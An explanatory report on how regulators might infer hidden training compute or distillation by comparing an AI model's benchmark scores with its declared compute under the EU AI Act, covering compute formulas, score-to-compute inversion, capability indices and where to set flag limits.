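# Inferring hidden training compute or distillation from an AI model's capability

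## What does it mean for a model to be too capable for its declared compute?

Training an AI model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, and models trained with more of them generally do better on tests. An outsider can therefore compare a developer's account of how much computation a model took with how well the model performs. Suppose a developer releases a language model called Heron and declares that training took 6 × 10^24 operations. Heron gets 80% on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks on which models are scored. Other models trained with about 6 × 10^24 operations usually get 65% on it, and the ones that get 80% usually needed about 6 × 10^25. (Heron and all its figures are invented.)

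Heron performs like a model trained with ten times its declared compute. The developer may have used that much compute without disclosing it, or may have trained Heron on the answers of a stronger model that someone else built. The developer may also have better methods or cleaner data than its competitors. We cannot tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

### Counting the operations

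A model's *training compute* is the total number of floating point operations (FLOP) used to train it. These operations are the additions and multiplications that chips perform on numbers with a fractional part. The model's *declared compute* is the figure the developer reports, or one that can be derived from other information the developer publishes.

Working out the figure from published details is easier than it sounds. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the standard approximation:

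C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that are active for each piece of text, and D is the number of training tokens (words or fragments of words). Running the model forward over one token takes about 2N operations, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N, bringing the total to 6N per token. If Heron has 50 billion active parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the declared figure.

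The formula leaves out the compute used by attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the words of a passage to one another. That compute grows with the length of the passage, but the omission hardly matters in practice. For Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. The gap is about 6%, which is small compared with a factor of ten.

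Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but they usually have to take the developer's word for the number of training tokens.

### Why compute predicts scores

A larger model can hold more patterns, and a longer training run shows it more examples. Kaplan and colleagues quantified this in 2020 with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's test loss, its error in predicting the next token of text it has never seen, falls smoothly as the model, its data and its compute grow. Owen showed in 2024 that test loss helps to predict benchmark scores. Erben and colleagues, who set out this chain from compute to loss to scores, say that its second link is loose. In their reading of the evidence, compute correlates only weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. Heron's 80% on one benchmark is therefore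 weaker evidence about its training compute than it looks, and the same result across a dozen benchmarks would be much stronger evidence.

The chain also describes pre-training, the first long run on a large body of text. Post-training, the later and usually smaller phase that shapes a model's skills and behaviour, can raise scores out of proportion to the compute it uses. DeepSeek put roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model into post-training, and Erben and colleagues judge that reasoning improved far more than one would expect from that share, though they note that this is a single data point.

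### What a low figure is worth

The main law that depends on declared compute is the EU AI Act of 2024, which places extra duties on the providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the Act's classification rule, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in this class, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change that number as technology changes, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25.

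A provider that crosses the threshold, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must then test the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks the model poses across the Union, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source developers may be exempt from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, but only if they are below the threshold.

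Heron is exempt from all of this at 6 × 10^24 FLOP but subject to all of it at 6 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues see two ways for a provider to exploit the gap: understating the compute of a run it reports, or not declaring the model at all. Getting caught now carries heavier penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable.

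The largest developers have little reason to understate their training compute. Their flagship models are so plainly over 10^25 FLOP that nobody would believe a lower figure, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The declared figure matters most for models in the middle, which use enough compute to pass 10^25 but are too ordinary by current standards to be designated on capability alone. This group is growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025 and forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Training at this scale is also not very expensive. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and they recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, partly because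 the present one would catch too many models.

### Running the relation backwards

Erben and colleagues briefly suggest that regulators could use the scaling relation between pre-training compute and benchmark scores in reverse. A regulator would estimate the compute that normally produces a model's scores and compare it with the declared figure. The check needs no confidential information, because a regulator can benchmark any model it can use without seeing the architecture, data or chips. They write that the method could in theory both test reported figures and uncover training runs that nobody reported. They give the example of spot-checking models whose declared compute is clearly below the threshold.

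Four outside experts wrote the study, and the Joint Research Centre published it with a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position. The experts describe their chapter on verification as an overview of the available options and say they do not intend to recommend a particular regime. Their executive summary goes a little further and suggests that a model performing unusually well for its reported compute should trigger further investigation. Neither passage contains a fitted curve, an error rate or a rule for what counts as "unusually well".

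The *baseline curve* is the fitted relation between training compute and capability among models whose compute is taken as known. Fitting it is a separate problem. A model's *compute excess* is the compute its scores imply on that curve, divided by its declared compute. Heron's is 6 × 10^25 over 6 × 10^24, or 10. A *flag* is a finding that a model's compute excess is above a set limit, called the *flag limit*, and needs explaining. Heron gets a flag if the flag limit is 5, but not if it is 20.

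The flag limit is a ratio, while the legal threshold is an amount of compute, so a model can exceed one without exceeding the other. A small model declared at 10^23 FLOP that scores like one trained with 2 × 10^24 has an excess of 20, which is enough for a flag under the limit of 5. Yet both figures are far below 10^25, so the systemic-risk duties would not apply either way. If a model declared at 9 × 10^24 scores like one trained with 1.2 × 10^25, and the scores are right, its provider has broken the law. But the excess is only 1.3, and the relation between compute and scores is too loose for any method based on it to distinguish that from noise. This may be why Erben and colleagues speak of models *clearly* below the threshold. The method can at best catch a provider that hides most of a large run, not one that declares a run just above the threshold as just below it.

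### What else produces an excess

A ratio can be large because its denominator is too small or its numerator is too large, and each can happen in several ways.

Hidden compute, meaning compute used to train the released model but left out of the declaration, makes the denominator too small. A developer might understate the number of tokens or omit a whole phase, such as reasoning training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to work through many steps before answering. Heron has 50 billion active parameters, so a true total of 6 × 10^25 FLOP would mean 200 trillion training tokens. The largest runs that Erben and colleagues knew of in 2025 processed dozens of trillions. If the developer hid compute on that scale, a secretly longer pre-training run is not the most likely explanation. The developer could instead have started Heron from a larger model and declared only the work done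 afterwards.

Declared compute can also be low without any dishonesty, because the counting rules leave room for interpretation. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The total could be counted as 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest constituent, which gives the lower figure, but they acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. The 6ND formula also counts only the active parameters of a mixture of experts, while the model's scores may benefit from all of them. Low-precision designs can shift the count even further. For BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations, Erben and colleagues suggest that the formula's coefficient might fall from 6 to 0.16. This number is rough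 because they derive it from energy use, but it would cut the declared compute of an otherwise identical run by a factor of about 38.

Distillation can make a model look too capable for its declared compute. A developer trains its model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher), so the student's scores reflect compute that went into the teacher but is missing from the student's own 6ND total. Whether the declared figure should include the teacher's compute is partly a legal question. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm summary, the Commission counts the original model's compute when it decides whether a distilled variant is a general-purpose model. This is simple enough when one company makes both models, but much harder when the teacher belongs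 to a competitor whose training compute is secret. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by a model) if other developers could reuse the data, but they note that a recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Two honest developers could read this differently and declare different figures for the same work.

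Better algorithms raise scores with little or no extra compute. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, a technique called direct preference optimisation. Erben and colleagues estimate that this step took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of what the underlying model had needed, and the average score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. On Heron's benchmark, 15 points separate models whose compute differs tenfold. If each multiplication of compute by the same factor adds the same number of points, a three-point gain is worth a factor of about 1.6 in compute. A few such improvements together could account for most of Heron's excess. A model can also score higher without further training by thinking for longer, which uses more test-time compute (compute spent while answering).

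Better data can do the same, at least on narrow tests. Erben and colleagues cite 2023 work by Liu and colleagues in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 45% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Further training on high-quality synthetic data raised the score to 68% and used about 2% as much compute as the earlier training. Because a model wrote the data, this is arguably also a case of distillation. Small models improved in this way seem less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of problem, which is another reason to distrust excess capability that appears on only one benchmark.

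A high score can also come from contamination, meaning the benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. The model may then be reproducing memorized answers, in which case its score overstates what it can do. This can happen by accident, because training text comes from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions.

Finally, the baseline may be wrong. Heron's implied 6 × 10^25 FLOP depends on the compute figures for the models on the curve, and many of those figures are missing. Epoch AI, which keeps a widely used database of AI models, counts 70 notable base models for 2023 in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), and only 44 of them had a known compute value. If the values for the models that score like Heron were double the true figures, correcting them would reduce Heron's excess from 10 to 5 and, with a flag limit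 of 5, remove the flag.

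## How can training compute be estimated from benchmark scores?

Heron's implied figure of 6 × 10^25 FLOP came from a rough look at which other models score 80%. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a more careful way to estimate compute from benchmark scores, meant to fill gaps in Epoch AI's database rather than to check up on developers. It is the last choice of three methods. Epoch AI's researchers prefer to count operations from a model's architecture and data. Failing that, they multiply the chip-hours of a training run by the speed of the chips and a utilisation rate, usually 30% to 50% for large runs. They use benchmark scores when they have too little detail for either method, and a regulator who distrusts a developer's details is in much the same position.

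### Epoch AI's procedure

Estimation starts with models that have known training compute and scores on many of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's examples are the models Llama 3, Mistral Large and Nemotron 4, and the benchmarks MMLU (a broad test of academic and professional knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and BigCodeBench (programming). The data must exclude compute figures that were themselves estimated from benchmark scores.

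Each benchmark then gets its own curve. A straight line won't do, because a score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so Epoch AI uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens at both ends:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − m)))

Here s is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, m is the value of x at which a model scores 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. Fitting means choosing a and m so that the curve passes as close as possible to the known models. Suppose the fit for Heron's benchmark gives m = 23.97 and a = 0.77. A model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP (x = 24.78) should then score 65%, and one trained with ten times as much should score 80%.

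To go from a score to compute, we solve the same equation for x:

x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

For Heron's 80%, s / (1 − s) is 4, and its natural logarithm is 1.386. Dividing by 0.77 gives 1.80, so x is 25.77, which corresponds to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Repeating the calculation for each of Heron's benchmarks gives a set of compute estimates. If eleven of them cluster around 8 × 10^24 and only one reaches 6 × 10^25, the problem is probably with that one benchmark, and the declaration looks fine.

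Epoch AI also cross-validates the estimates by holding back some of the scores and checking that the fitted values remain reasonable without them. This protects against a result that depends on one or two data points, but it does not show that the estimate is right. An auditor would want a tougher test, such as hiding the compute of each known model in turn and measuring how far the curve's estimate is from the known value.

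The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of comparison models. When Epoch AI ran several dozen models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, DeepSeek-V2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B both scored 42%, but DeepSeek-V2 was trained with about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP and Nemotron-4 with 1.8 × 10^25. A single curve that predicts compute from score can't fit both. Epoch AI therefore suggests fitting the curve only to models with similar algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a training method yields per unit of compute. For the leading language models of 2024, it used models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

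That is sensible for filling in a missing value, but awkward in an audit, because the auditor first has to decide how good Heron's developer is at training models, which is one of the things in dispute. An auditor who assumes DeepSeek's efficiency will get a compute estimate 18 times lower than one who assumes Nemotron's.

Finally, Epoch AI adds whatever else it knows about the developer's computing resources. An auditor can do the same, since a company that never had the chips for 6 × 10^25 FLOP cannot have used that much. But the auditor has to leave the declared figure out of the mixture, or the estimate will be biased towards the number it is supposed to test.

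### From 18 points to 32 times the compute

GPQA Diamond has a published slope, which makes the inversion easy to do by hand. Epoch AI found that above 10^24 FLOP, scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. In this range the sigmoid is nearly straight, and the compute excess is

excess = 10^(surplus / 12)

where the surplus is the number of points by which a model beats the score its declared compute predicts. If the declared compute predicts 40% and the model scores 58%, the surplus is 18 points and the excess is 10^1.5, or about 32.

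The same 18-point surplus implies only 11 times the compute on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, where Epoch AI found that scores rise about 17 points per tenfold increase in training compute. The trend on that benchmark is also much noisier.

Small errors in a benchmark score become large errors in the compute estimate because the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a fixed factor. On GPQA Diamond, doubling compute adds only 3.6 points. The spread of each model's accuracy in Epoch AI's table is typically 2 to 3 points, and a run that scores 2.5 points too high by chance raises the implied compute by a factor of 1.6. Averaging several runs reduces this error, but not errors caused by a badly worded prompt or a leaked question.

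The error grows towards the top and bottom of the curve, where the sigmoid is flat. For a small error in the score, the resulting error in x is roughly

error in x ≈ error in s / (a × s × (1 − s))

The product s × (1 − s) is 0.25 at a score of 50% but only 0.0475 at 95%, so the same small error in the score shifts x about five times as much at 95%. On Heron's curve, moving from 50% to 52% multiplies the implied compute by 1.3, while moving from 95% to 97% multiplies it by 4.9. At Heron's score of 80%, the estimate is already more sensitive to error than at 50%, and a three-point error in either direction would put its excess anywhere between 6 and 18. At 100% the formula has no finite answer, so an auditor can get only a lower bound.

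Scores near the floor are just as unreliable for estimating compute. GPQA questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing yields about 25%. Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP struggle to beat chance, and some do worse because they mishandle the question format. Yi-1.5-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 6% with 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP, while Meta's Llama 3-8B scored 30% with 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 24-point gap would imply a hundredfold difference, but the two models used almost the same amount.

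A benchmark's floor and ceiling can also differ from 0% and 100%. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that, before combining scores, Epoch rescales each benchmark so that guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score counts as one. A raw score of 40% on a four-option test becomes 20%. The first version of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of its questions in Tiers 1 to 3, so even a perfect model could not be expected to score much above 57%. An auditor who assumed a ceiling of 100% would mistake a nearly perfect model for a middling one and greatly underestimate its training compute.

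### Merging many benchmarks into one score

Each benchmark is informative over only part of the range, so a baseline that covers both small and large models has to combine several. There are two established ways to do this.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the sigmoid, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50% on it. The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams.

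Training compute does not appear in this equation, so the capability scale does not assume the relation an auditor wants to test. The method also works when many scores are missing. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. If two models have no benchmark in common, the fit can still compare them through other models that share benchmarks with both. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, since its capability estimate would be poorly constrained.

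The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fix WinoGrande, a commonsense reasoning test, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65.

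A single number for capability is a simplification, but the fitted model still explains on average 81% of the variation in results for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to show the reverse. A model with uneven strengths like these can have a large compute excess on one kind of task and none on another. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits capability into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests.

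Epoch AI maintains a running version of the Rosetta method, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and warns that a score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

In November 2026 the index changed to a Bayesian method, described in a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. The entry in Epoch AI's *Publications* lists better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. The Rosetta paper used the single set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the scores. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the new method finds a range of plausible values for each and reports a 90% credible interval around a model's capability. It also lets the amount of noise differ between benchmarks and assumes that the noise shrinks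 as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. An auditor could convert the credible interval into a range of implied compute, which would show the uncertainty that a single figure leaves out.

A benchmark's slope affects how precisely it can distinguish between models and over what range. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes more precisely between models near its own difficulty level but is almost useless elsewhere, while WeirdML is less precise but works over a much wider range.

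Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead combine benchmarks using principal component analysis. Given a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, this method finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most, then the next most important combination, and so on. For 77 base models from 21 families, the first combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The first is close to a weighted average of all the benchmarks. One of the other two emphasizes mathematics and code together, and the other mainly programming.

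Within a family of models built to the same recipe, the main component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, and the fit is tight (R² above 0.9). Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues use this to express any model's capability in the FLOP of one reference family, Llama 2:

log(equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w

Here P is the model's capability, a weighted sum of its components, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the Llama 2 line. The result is the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to match this one. Ruan and colleagues intended it as a readable unit for a graph's axis, not as an estimate of the compute actually used. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so any developer who has improved on its methods since then would appear to be hiding compute. The weights in P also depend on the task being predicted, so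 a model can have several Llama 2-equivalent compute figures.

Both methods end by subtracting an intercept from the model's capability and dividing by a slope. The Rosetta method is more practical for an auditor because public scores are often incomplete and principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table. The table Ruan and colleagues used was missing less than 1% of its entries.

### Turning a capability score into compute

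Ho and colleagues link their capability scale to training compute F with a straight line in the natural logarithm:

C = k × ln F + b

F = e^((C − b) / k)

The slope k measures how much capability rises when compute is multiplied by a given factor, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Since b rises as methods improve, it has to be estimated from models of about the same date as the one being tested. If a model's capability exceeds what its declared compute predicts by ΔC, then b cancels out and the implied compute is e^(ΔC / k) times the declared amount.

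A surplus of 0.3 is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The compute it implies depends heavily on k. Ho and colleagues estimated k separately for three families of Llama models, each with four members, and also fitted a slope to all the models with compute estimates.

| Source of k | k | Capability gained per doubling of compute | Excess implied by a surplus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 12 |
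| Average of the three families | 0.168 | 0.12 | 6 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.12 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 4.5 |
| All models together | 0.22 | 0.15 | 3.9 |

With a flag limit of 5, the same model is flagged under the first three values of k but not under the last two. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low slope for Llama 3.1, but they found no strong reason to exclude it. The slope for all models is probably too high, because developers tended to use more compute and better methods at the same time, so some of the gains from better methods are attributed to compute. An auditor who uses 0.22 will be too lenient, and one who uses 0.12 may well be too harsh. Each family has only four models, so the evidence is weak either way.

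The straight line is an assumption. Ho and colleagues point out that new methods might change k as well as b, which would make the gain from better methods depend on the size of the run. They did not have enough data to check this.

Errors in measured capability come on top of this. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an online essay, treats each benchmark as an instrument whose error bar widens away from the middle of its range. In its simplified version of the Epoch index, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath corresponds to 161.6 ± 0.75 index points, and a score of 95% to 176 ± 4. The 20 index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to about 0.7 to 0.8 on the Rosetta scale. With this rough conversion and k = 0.168, the error at 50% changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.2, and the error at 95% by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7. These factors cover the noise in one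 benchmark but not the uncertainty in k.

Developers may also train with particular benchmarks in mind. Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading AI companies have publicly reported with estimates from benchmarks they have not. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average, but the gap was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that developers do this. At k = 0.168, though, a 0.12-unit difference doubles the implied compute, so an auditor would benefit from including benchmarks that developers do not report.

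### The token budget is part of the measurement

All these calculations treat a model's score as a fixed property, but the scores of models that reason at length or work as agents on long tasks also depend on test-time compute. Evaluators usually limit this compute with a token budget, the maximum amount of text a model may process during a task.

*More compute, more capability*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on software engineering benchmarks. On mathematics and academic questions, the gain was about 22%, with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. In AISI's own set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could handle tasks that take a skilled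 person about 40 minutes, at an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens and no further training, this rose to about 4 hours.

Extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the score of every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual token budget.

Comparing scores obtained under different budgets can suggest a compute excess where there is none, and a tight budget can hide a real one. If a larger budget adds six points to a model's score on a benchmark with GPQA Diamond's slope, the implied training compute triples. Reasoning training and longer answers together have an even larger effect. In Epoch AI's runs on GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 49% and its o1-preview, a model that reasons before answering, scored 70%. That 21-point gap would imply 56 times the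 training compute. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model, but a 56-fold increase is a much less plausible explanation than the change in how o1-preview learned to answer and how long it spent answering.

The published capability scores do not hold the thinking budget constant. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI takes a model's best score across its thinking-effort settings to capture the upper end of what it can do. That suits a ranking of models, but when the score is used to estimate training compute, a model with a very long thinking mode gets credit for compute that was never part of its training.

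Giving the model under test and the baseline models the same token budget, prompts and tools helps, but AISI also found that newer models gain more from additional tokens than older ones do. A recent model compared with older baselines will therefore tend to show a larger excess at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, even when every model gets the same budget. An auditor would need to run the comparison at several budgets and report how the excess changes.

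## How much do models trained with the same compute differ, and where should the flag limit be set?

Models with honestly reported compute scatter around the baseline curve, sometimes very widely, and a useful flag limit has to lie outside most of that scatter. By Epoch AI's figures, Meta's Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B each took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.8 × 10^24. On MATH Level 5 they scored 22%, 39% and 58%, respectively. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 36 points between the lowest and highest scores would imply a 130-fold difference in compute. The 17 points between the two Meta models, released three months apart, would imply a tenfold difference. On GPQA Diamond the same pair scored 38% and 45%, which would imply only a 3.8-fold difference.

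### The spread in units of compute

The best measurement of this scatter comes from an attempt to find out whether leading developers have secret methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, with the equation

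ln(s / (1 − s)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + ε

Here s is the score after a correction for guessing and C is the training compute. The period and developer terms capture what models of the same date, or from the same company, have in common. Whatever remains is ε, the part of the score that belongs to the individual model. The estimate of β is 0.79, and dividing ε by β turns the leftover into a compute factor:

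factor = 10^(ε / β)

If the equation predicts 40% and the model scores 50%, ε is 0.41 and the factor is 3.3.

Among models from ten major developers, the model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as the model at the 10th on MMLU-Pro, and 186 times as efficiently on MATH Level 5. If these efficiencies are log-normally distributed, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is 0.63 in log₁₀ compute on MMLU-Pro and 0.89 on MATH Level 5. A typical model is therefore off the curve by a factor of about 4 in compute on MMLU-Pro and 8 on MATH Level 5, even after adjusting for its date and developer.

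An auditor who leaves out the developer term will see more scatter than that. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times. Their coefficients imply that Microsoft is roughly 13 times as efficient as Meta. False flags would therefore fall repeatedly on the few companies with the best methods or data. But if the auditor includes the term and a company under-reports every model's compute by the same factor, the equation will attribute that factor to the company's skill, and none of its models will stand out.

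The spread in compute may also be wider among large models, which are the ones the law covers. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median compute, β was 1.10 for the smaller half and 0.47 for the larger. The same jump from 40% to 50% therefore implies 2.3 times as much compute among small models and 7.4 times as much among large ones. The slopes are uncertain because each half has only 61 models. A single sigmoid would give the same β in both halves, so the lower β may partly reflect bad data. The compute figures for the large proprietary models are outsiders' estimates, and random errors in compute flatten a fitted slope.

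Other evidence suggests a tighter relation, at least under favourable conditions. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted sigmoids to the scores of smaller models and used the curves to predict the scores of models up to ten times larger. On aggregate scores for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the average absolute error was 6 percentage points. If the errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 7.5 points. On a benchmark like Heron's, which rises 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, 7.5 points is 0.5 in log₁₀ compute.

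Several studies report only R², the share of variation that the fit explains, and this cannot be read as a spread without one more number. If S is the standard deviation of log compute among the models in the fit, the scatter in compute is

spread = S × √((1 − R²) / R²)

A fit over a huge range of compute can have a high R² even when individual models fall far from the fitted line. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an online post, fits the length of task a model can complete against training compute and finds an R² of 0.73, which makes the spread about 0.6 × S. For the single-recipe families that Ruan and colleagues studied, R² was above 0.9, so the spread is at most a third of S. The three sizes of Llama 2 have an S of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, which gives a spread of around 0.15, or a factor of 1.4. Models built to one recipe are therefore very predictable, but an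 auditor rarely knows whether the model under test follows the same recipe as its predecessors.

Part of the measured spread comes from errors in the compute estimates. Epoch AI gives the compute figures in its database 90% bands of a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. These correspond to standard deviations of about 0.29, 0.61 and 0.91 in log₁₀ compute. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so if every figure behind the measured spread of 0.63 were "confident", the real differences between models would have a standard deviation of √(0.63² − 0.29²), or 0.56. If they were all "likely", the errors would account for nearly all of the 0.63. In both cases the errors widen the measured spread, which raises the flag limit and lets more hidden compute go undetected.

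### A boundary at the 98th percentile

An auditor can draw a curve near the top of the models' scores instead of through the middle. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) draws such a curve from about 5,000 existing model evaluations, mostly from a public leaderboard for open models, and more than 2,000 new ones. The curve is meant to estimate what score a developer can realistically reach with a given compute budget, but an auditor can also use it to identify scores that are surprisingly high for a declared budget.

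Each data point is a post-trained model, plotted at the pre-training compute of its base model. Zhang and colleagues fitted a sigmoid for each of six benchmarks so that about 98% of models should fall on or below it. The boundaries at 10^24 FLOP are as follows.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the 98th-percentile boundary, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 82.8% |
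| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps over a story | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

For a model declared at 10^24 FLOP, a GPQA score of 60% is far above the flag limit, while 40% is unremarkable. DeepSeek-V2, which scored 42% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, would be almost exactly at the limit if the two test set-ups were comparable.

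The technique is called quantile regression. Ordinary curve fitting penalises misses equally in both directions, so the curve runs through the middle of the points. Quantile regression penalises them unequally. At the 98th percentile, the penalty is 0.98 for a model one point above the curve and 0.02 for a model one point below. Raising the curve slightly reduces the total penalty by 0.98 times the rise for each model above it and increases it by 0.02 times the rise for each model below. These effects cancel when there are 49 models below the curve for each one above, so the best fit leaves 2% of the models above it.

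Fitting the curve to one set of models doesn't guarantee that 2% of the next set will exceed it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting the curve to models from one period and measuring its *coverage*, the share of models from the following period that fell on or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, coverage was within 2 percentage points of the 98% target. Mathematics was the main exception, because its curve kept rising over time.

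A coverage error of 2 points is good for planning a budget but much less adequate for policing, because it means that anywhere from 0% to 4% of honest models exceed the line. A regulator who tests 200 models and plans for 4 false flags could get none or 8. The largest errors were also concentrated in a few bands of medium-to-high compute, and the legal threshold lies at the top of that range. The biggest base models with at least ten derivatives in any period have around 70 billion parameters, and one of them, Llama 3.1-70B, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Very little data therefore constrains the curve above 10^25 FLOP.

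The best score anyone has achieved at each level of compute is a poor flag limit, partly because it depends on how many people have tried. More than 600 of the leaderboard models descend from Llama 3-8B, while some other base models have only about ten descendants. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 600 attempts is on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten only about 1.5, even if both base models are equally good.

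A single unusual model can also distort the maximum score. Zhang and colleagues point to a derivative of Llama 3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name, which scored 83% on BBH and 48% on MATH Level 5. The next-best models built on the same base reached 36% and 8%. They did not investigate the cause, but they say that other developers usually reproduce a real improvement in method, while an isolated spike may come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked questions. If the flag limit were set at the maximum, any model with similar declared compute could score up to 83% on BBH without being flagged.

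### What each kind of limit misses

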